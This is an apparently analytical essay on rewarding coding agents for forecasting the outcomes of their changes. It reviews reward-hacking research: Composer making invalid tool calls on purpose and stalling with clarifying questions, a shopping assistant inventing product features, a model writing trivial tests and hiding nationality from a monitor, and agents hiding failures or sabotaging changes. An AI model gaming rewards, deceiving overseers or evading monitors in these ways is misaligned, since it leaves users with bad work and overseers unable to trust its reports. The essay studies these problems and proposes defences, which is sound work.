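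The log score caused a collapse in an artificial task, though not on HotpotQA. In the artificial task, the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer. When trained with correctness plus the log score, it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every question. With the Brier score instead, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02. Damani and colleagues think the collapse depends on the data and the size of the model, so a team that sees no collapse in a small trial could still see one later.

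On six datasets the model had not trained on, the combined reward cut calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21 without lowering accuracy, but 0.21 is still large. A checker could also mark every answer immediately in these experiments, whereas a team merging code would have to detect a collapse from outcomes that arrive three months later.

The last row tests the idea, from the discussion of credit assignment, of updating only the text that the agent writes after finishing its work. This prevented the collapse, because the forecasting score could no longer reinforce bad answers. But the model's confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers. The starting model may be part of the cause, since training on correctness alone can leave a model's output with little variety.

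### A stake in success

If r is the reported chance of success, the combined reward is 2r − r² after a success and −r² after a failure. This is like paying r² for a bet that returns 2r if the change succeeds. An agent that reports 95% pays about 0.90 for a bet that returns 1.90 on success, and an agent that reports zero places no bet.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, prove that every rule that rewards an expert for honestly recommending the best action amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. They also prove that, apart from the recommendation, such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected value. If the team also rewards the agent for accurate separate probabilities of a revert and an incident, the reward will sometimes favour worse code whose outcome is easier to predict.

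There is an exception when the team knows the best option beats every other by at least some minimum amount. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes rewarding the result and adding a forecasting score too small to change which option is best. But if the minimum advantage is 0.02 points, a Brier score has to be divided by 50. The difference in score between an honest 5% forecast and a 1% forecast then falls from 0.0016 to 0.00003, which would hardly affect training.

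An agent that can act after forecasting may also score well by making its forecast come true. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the example of a company that runs a betting market on whether its product will launch successfully. An employee who has bet against the launch can profit by sabotaging it. They call a scoring method "principal-aligned" if it gives nobody a reason for such sabotage, and work out which proper scoring rules qualify.

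The Brier score alone can reward an agent for causing a failure. An agent that has forecast a 70% risk loses 0.09 if the change fails and 0.49 if it succeeds, so it gains 0.40 by making the change fail. This matters if the agent has permission to revert code. With the bonus, success is always worth 2r more than failure, so the agent never gains by causing a failure. But it can still gain by avoiding a revert that the team would want. An agent that discovers on day 80 that its retry change is harmful scores best by leaving it in place until day 91. Agents with a stake in a change therefore shouldn't decide whether to revert it.

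Shi and colleagues also show that a principal-aligned method with n forecasters may have to pay out roughly n times as much as an ordinary one, because any of the forecasters could do the damage. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) adds that this line of work leaves out a principal who must use the forecasts to make a decision, as a team does when it decides whether to merge a change. A training system gives out reward points instead of money, so larger payouts aren't a problem, but it can cancel the bonus by accident. If eight forecasts share one outcome, each gets the same bonus, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Losing the bonus is harmless only if the forecasters can't affect what happens to the change.

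### Easy changes, vague claims and hidden failures

An agent that can choose its work can improve its score by picking safer changes, without sabotaging anything. If it edits only code comments, with a 0.1% risk, instead of making the retry change, its expected Brier loss falls from 0.0475 to 0.001. The success bonus strengthens this incentive, because the comment edit earns an expected 0.998 and the retry change 0.9025. The agent could also split one task into ten pull requests, nine of them trivial, and collect ten bonuses. A team can prevent this by assigning the tasks itself, giving one reward per task and comparing each score with the base rate for similar changes.

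An agent can benefit from making vague forecasts if the team drops every forecast it can't settle. For example, an outage can't settle a forecast of "safe under normal load", because someone can always argue that the load was not normal. An agent would have an excellent record if it gave exact forecasts for safe changes and vague ones, or none at all, for risky changes.

The agent can also make failures harder to see. If the retry code marks a failed payment as "pending", the error rate falls and an incident review becomes less likely, but customers are no better off. An agent can learn to do this without intending to deceive. Changes whose faults nobody noticed get higher rewards, so training reinforces whatever those changes have in common, including missing error messages.

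### Two exploits at Cursor

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described two similar exploits that arose in Cursor's real-time training of Composer. Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. In one of the exploits, Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task.

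Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, while a discarded example earns 0, so the agent scores higher on average by getting the example discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken tool calls in the data and counting them as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid losing points for bad code by not writing any. Clarifying questions are often useful, which made the behaviour harder to recognise as a fault. The reward never made asking too many questions worse than editing, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, though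 Jackson and colleagues don't explain the new formula.

In both cases the model had found an action that the reward did not cover, much as an agent can avoid a verdict by getting its change held back. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, where a cheating model gets a higher score. Users complain when the work doesn't get done, so each attempted exploit serves as a bug report. This argument is good for faults that users notice within an hour, but much weaker for a payment marked "pending", which might not produce a complaint for weeks and might never be traced to the agent's change.

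### What the remedies cost

The Cursor fix suggests a rule for forecasts. The team words the claim, the agent must give a probability for every change, and a missing or unusable answer scores −1, as in FutureWorld. The agent then gains nothing by being vague. This rule conflicts with the earlier advice to void a claim when its record has disappeared. A sensible compromise is to void the claim only if the agent could not have caused the gap. For example, the team would void a claim if a repository's owner deleted it, but not if the agent's own code stopped writing the log.

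The team should also determine the outcome from records that the agent can't edit, such as a protected commit history and incident reviews written by people. The agent would then need a separate review for some useful work, including improvements to alerts and logging. Protecting the records isn't enough, because the agent's code still controls the data the payment service produces about itself. The team also needs some evidence from outside the service, such as the bank's count of completed payments.

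A separate forecasting model removes the incentive to write predictable failures, since it doesn't write code. In a discussion of *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* on the forum LessWrong, a reader imagines a forecaster who bribes a leading election candidate to drop out, then bets on the rival. The reply concedes the problem but notes that a model that only makes predictions has no such power by default. Hudson's competition between forecasters has the same problem, since a forecaster that can secretly cause a failure would beat all its rivals.

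Using a separate model to make the forecasts may reduce their accuracy only slightly. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge the answers of a model trained on correctness alone. On HotpotQA, the second model did slightly worse than a single model trained with the combined reward, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.69 and a calibration error of 0.07 against 0.03. On mathematics problems, it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67) and had the same calibration error of 0.10. The main drawback was having to train and run two large models. A forecaster for code would also need to see the coding agent's full log, or it might miss warnings that the agent noticed but left out of its summary.

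### Should the agent learn from distant outcomes?

All these rewards depend on what happens after the merge. Researchers disagree about whether tying rewards to these outcomes is the best safeguard against a misleading agent or a new source of danger.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues for rating an AI's answers by their outcomes. When people rate an answer immediately, they have to predict how well its advice will turn out, and the answer influences that prediction. A model trained on such ratings can therefore score higher by making people too optimistic. A reviewer who rates the summary "safe to merge" before deployment is in the same position.

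Their experiment used a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, while the customer had to ask. A larger language model played the customer during training. With training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but customers' purchases got worse, and the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In the alternative, which Liang and colleagues call hindsight simulation, the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving the rating.

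They then tested the two resulting assistants on 200 people. Utility in the table is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
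| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the assistants apart until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can reward false claims, although the purchases were hypothetical and each had one clear requirement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect.

A software team could apply the method by replaying a month-end peak on a test copy of the payment service and showing the reviewer the result before asking for a rating. According to Liang and colleagues, the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead, as long as the agent's claims can't influence it. So for code, the simulation should run the retry change without using the agent's summary of it.

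Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn in *MONA* that an agent can learn to obtain a good outcome through a plan whose steps look harmless one by one, even if no reviewer understands how they work together. This can happen because a late reward also reinforces earlier steps. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, regardless of what actually follows.

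In a coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a task and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the task. It earned a high reward but did badly on a hidden set of better tests. With MONA and the same evaluator, the model earned a lower reward but wrote better code. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve.

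In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, for instance by describing the same finances more critically. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality. In a simple simulated world, agents trained with a long enough horizon also learned to block a camera with one box so that they could collect the reward twice.

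Farquhar and colleagues then tried something close to hindsight, passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the resulting loan decision. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, even though each step was still trained only on its own reward. They cite this result in a direct reply to Liang and colleagues, and recommend that overseers judge actions by foresight and address flattery and false claims by other means.

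The two results are easier to reconcile than the two recommendations, because showing an overseer the outcome helped when the outcome measure was right and did harm when it was wrong. In the shop, utility measured what customers wanted, and the assistant could not alter it. In the loan task, the score rewarded the use of nationality, which the researchers wanted to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has the opposite weakness, since the agent still gains by persuading the overseer that a step is useful. The shopping assistant misled its customers in the same way.

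The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for current systems, where the researchers expect people to notice and correct most exploits. They also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseers fail to appreciate. Their example is AlphaGo, a Go program that made a famous move experts first took for a mistake.

For the retry change, the two arguments can apply to different parts of the agent's work. If the agent makes its forecast after finishing the code, the forecast is a single step, and the 90-day outcome can correct it without reinforcing any earlier decision. A hidden plan could still develop in the code, so a cautious team could reward the code only for test results and reviewers' judgements. I think this division is reasonable, but neither group tested it.

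If a team connected the two parts by letting the trained forecaster judge new code, the forecaster could learn that people rarely revert code that hides its errors. The coding agent would then learn to write more of it. Farquhar and colleagues warn about a similar arrangement, in which an overseer asks a prediction market to judge the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying why. If the two parts stay separate, the agent learns to write safer code from a production failure only after a reviewer has understood what went wrong.
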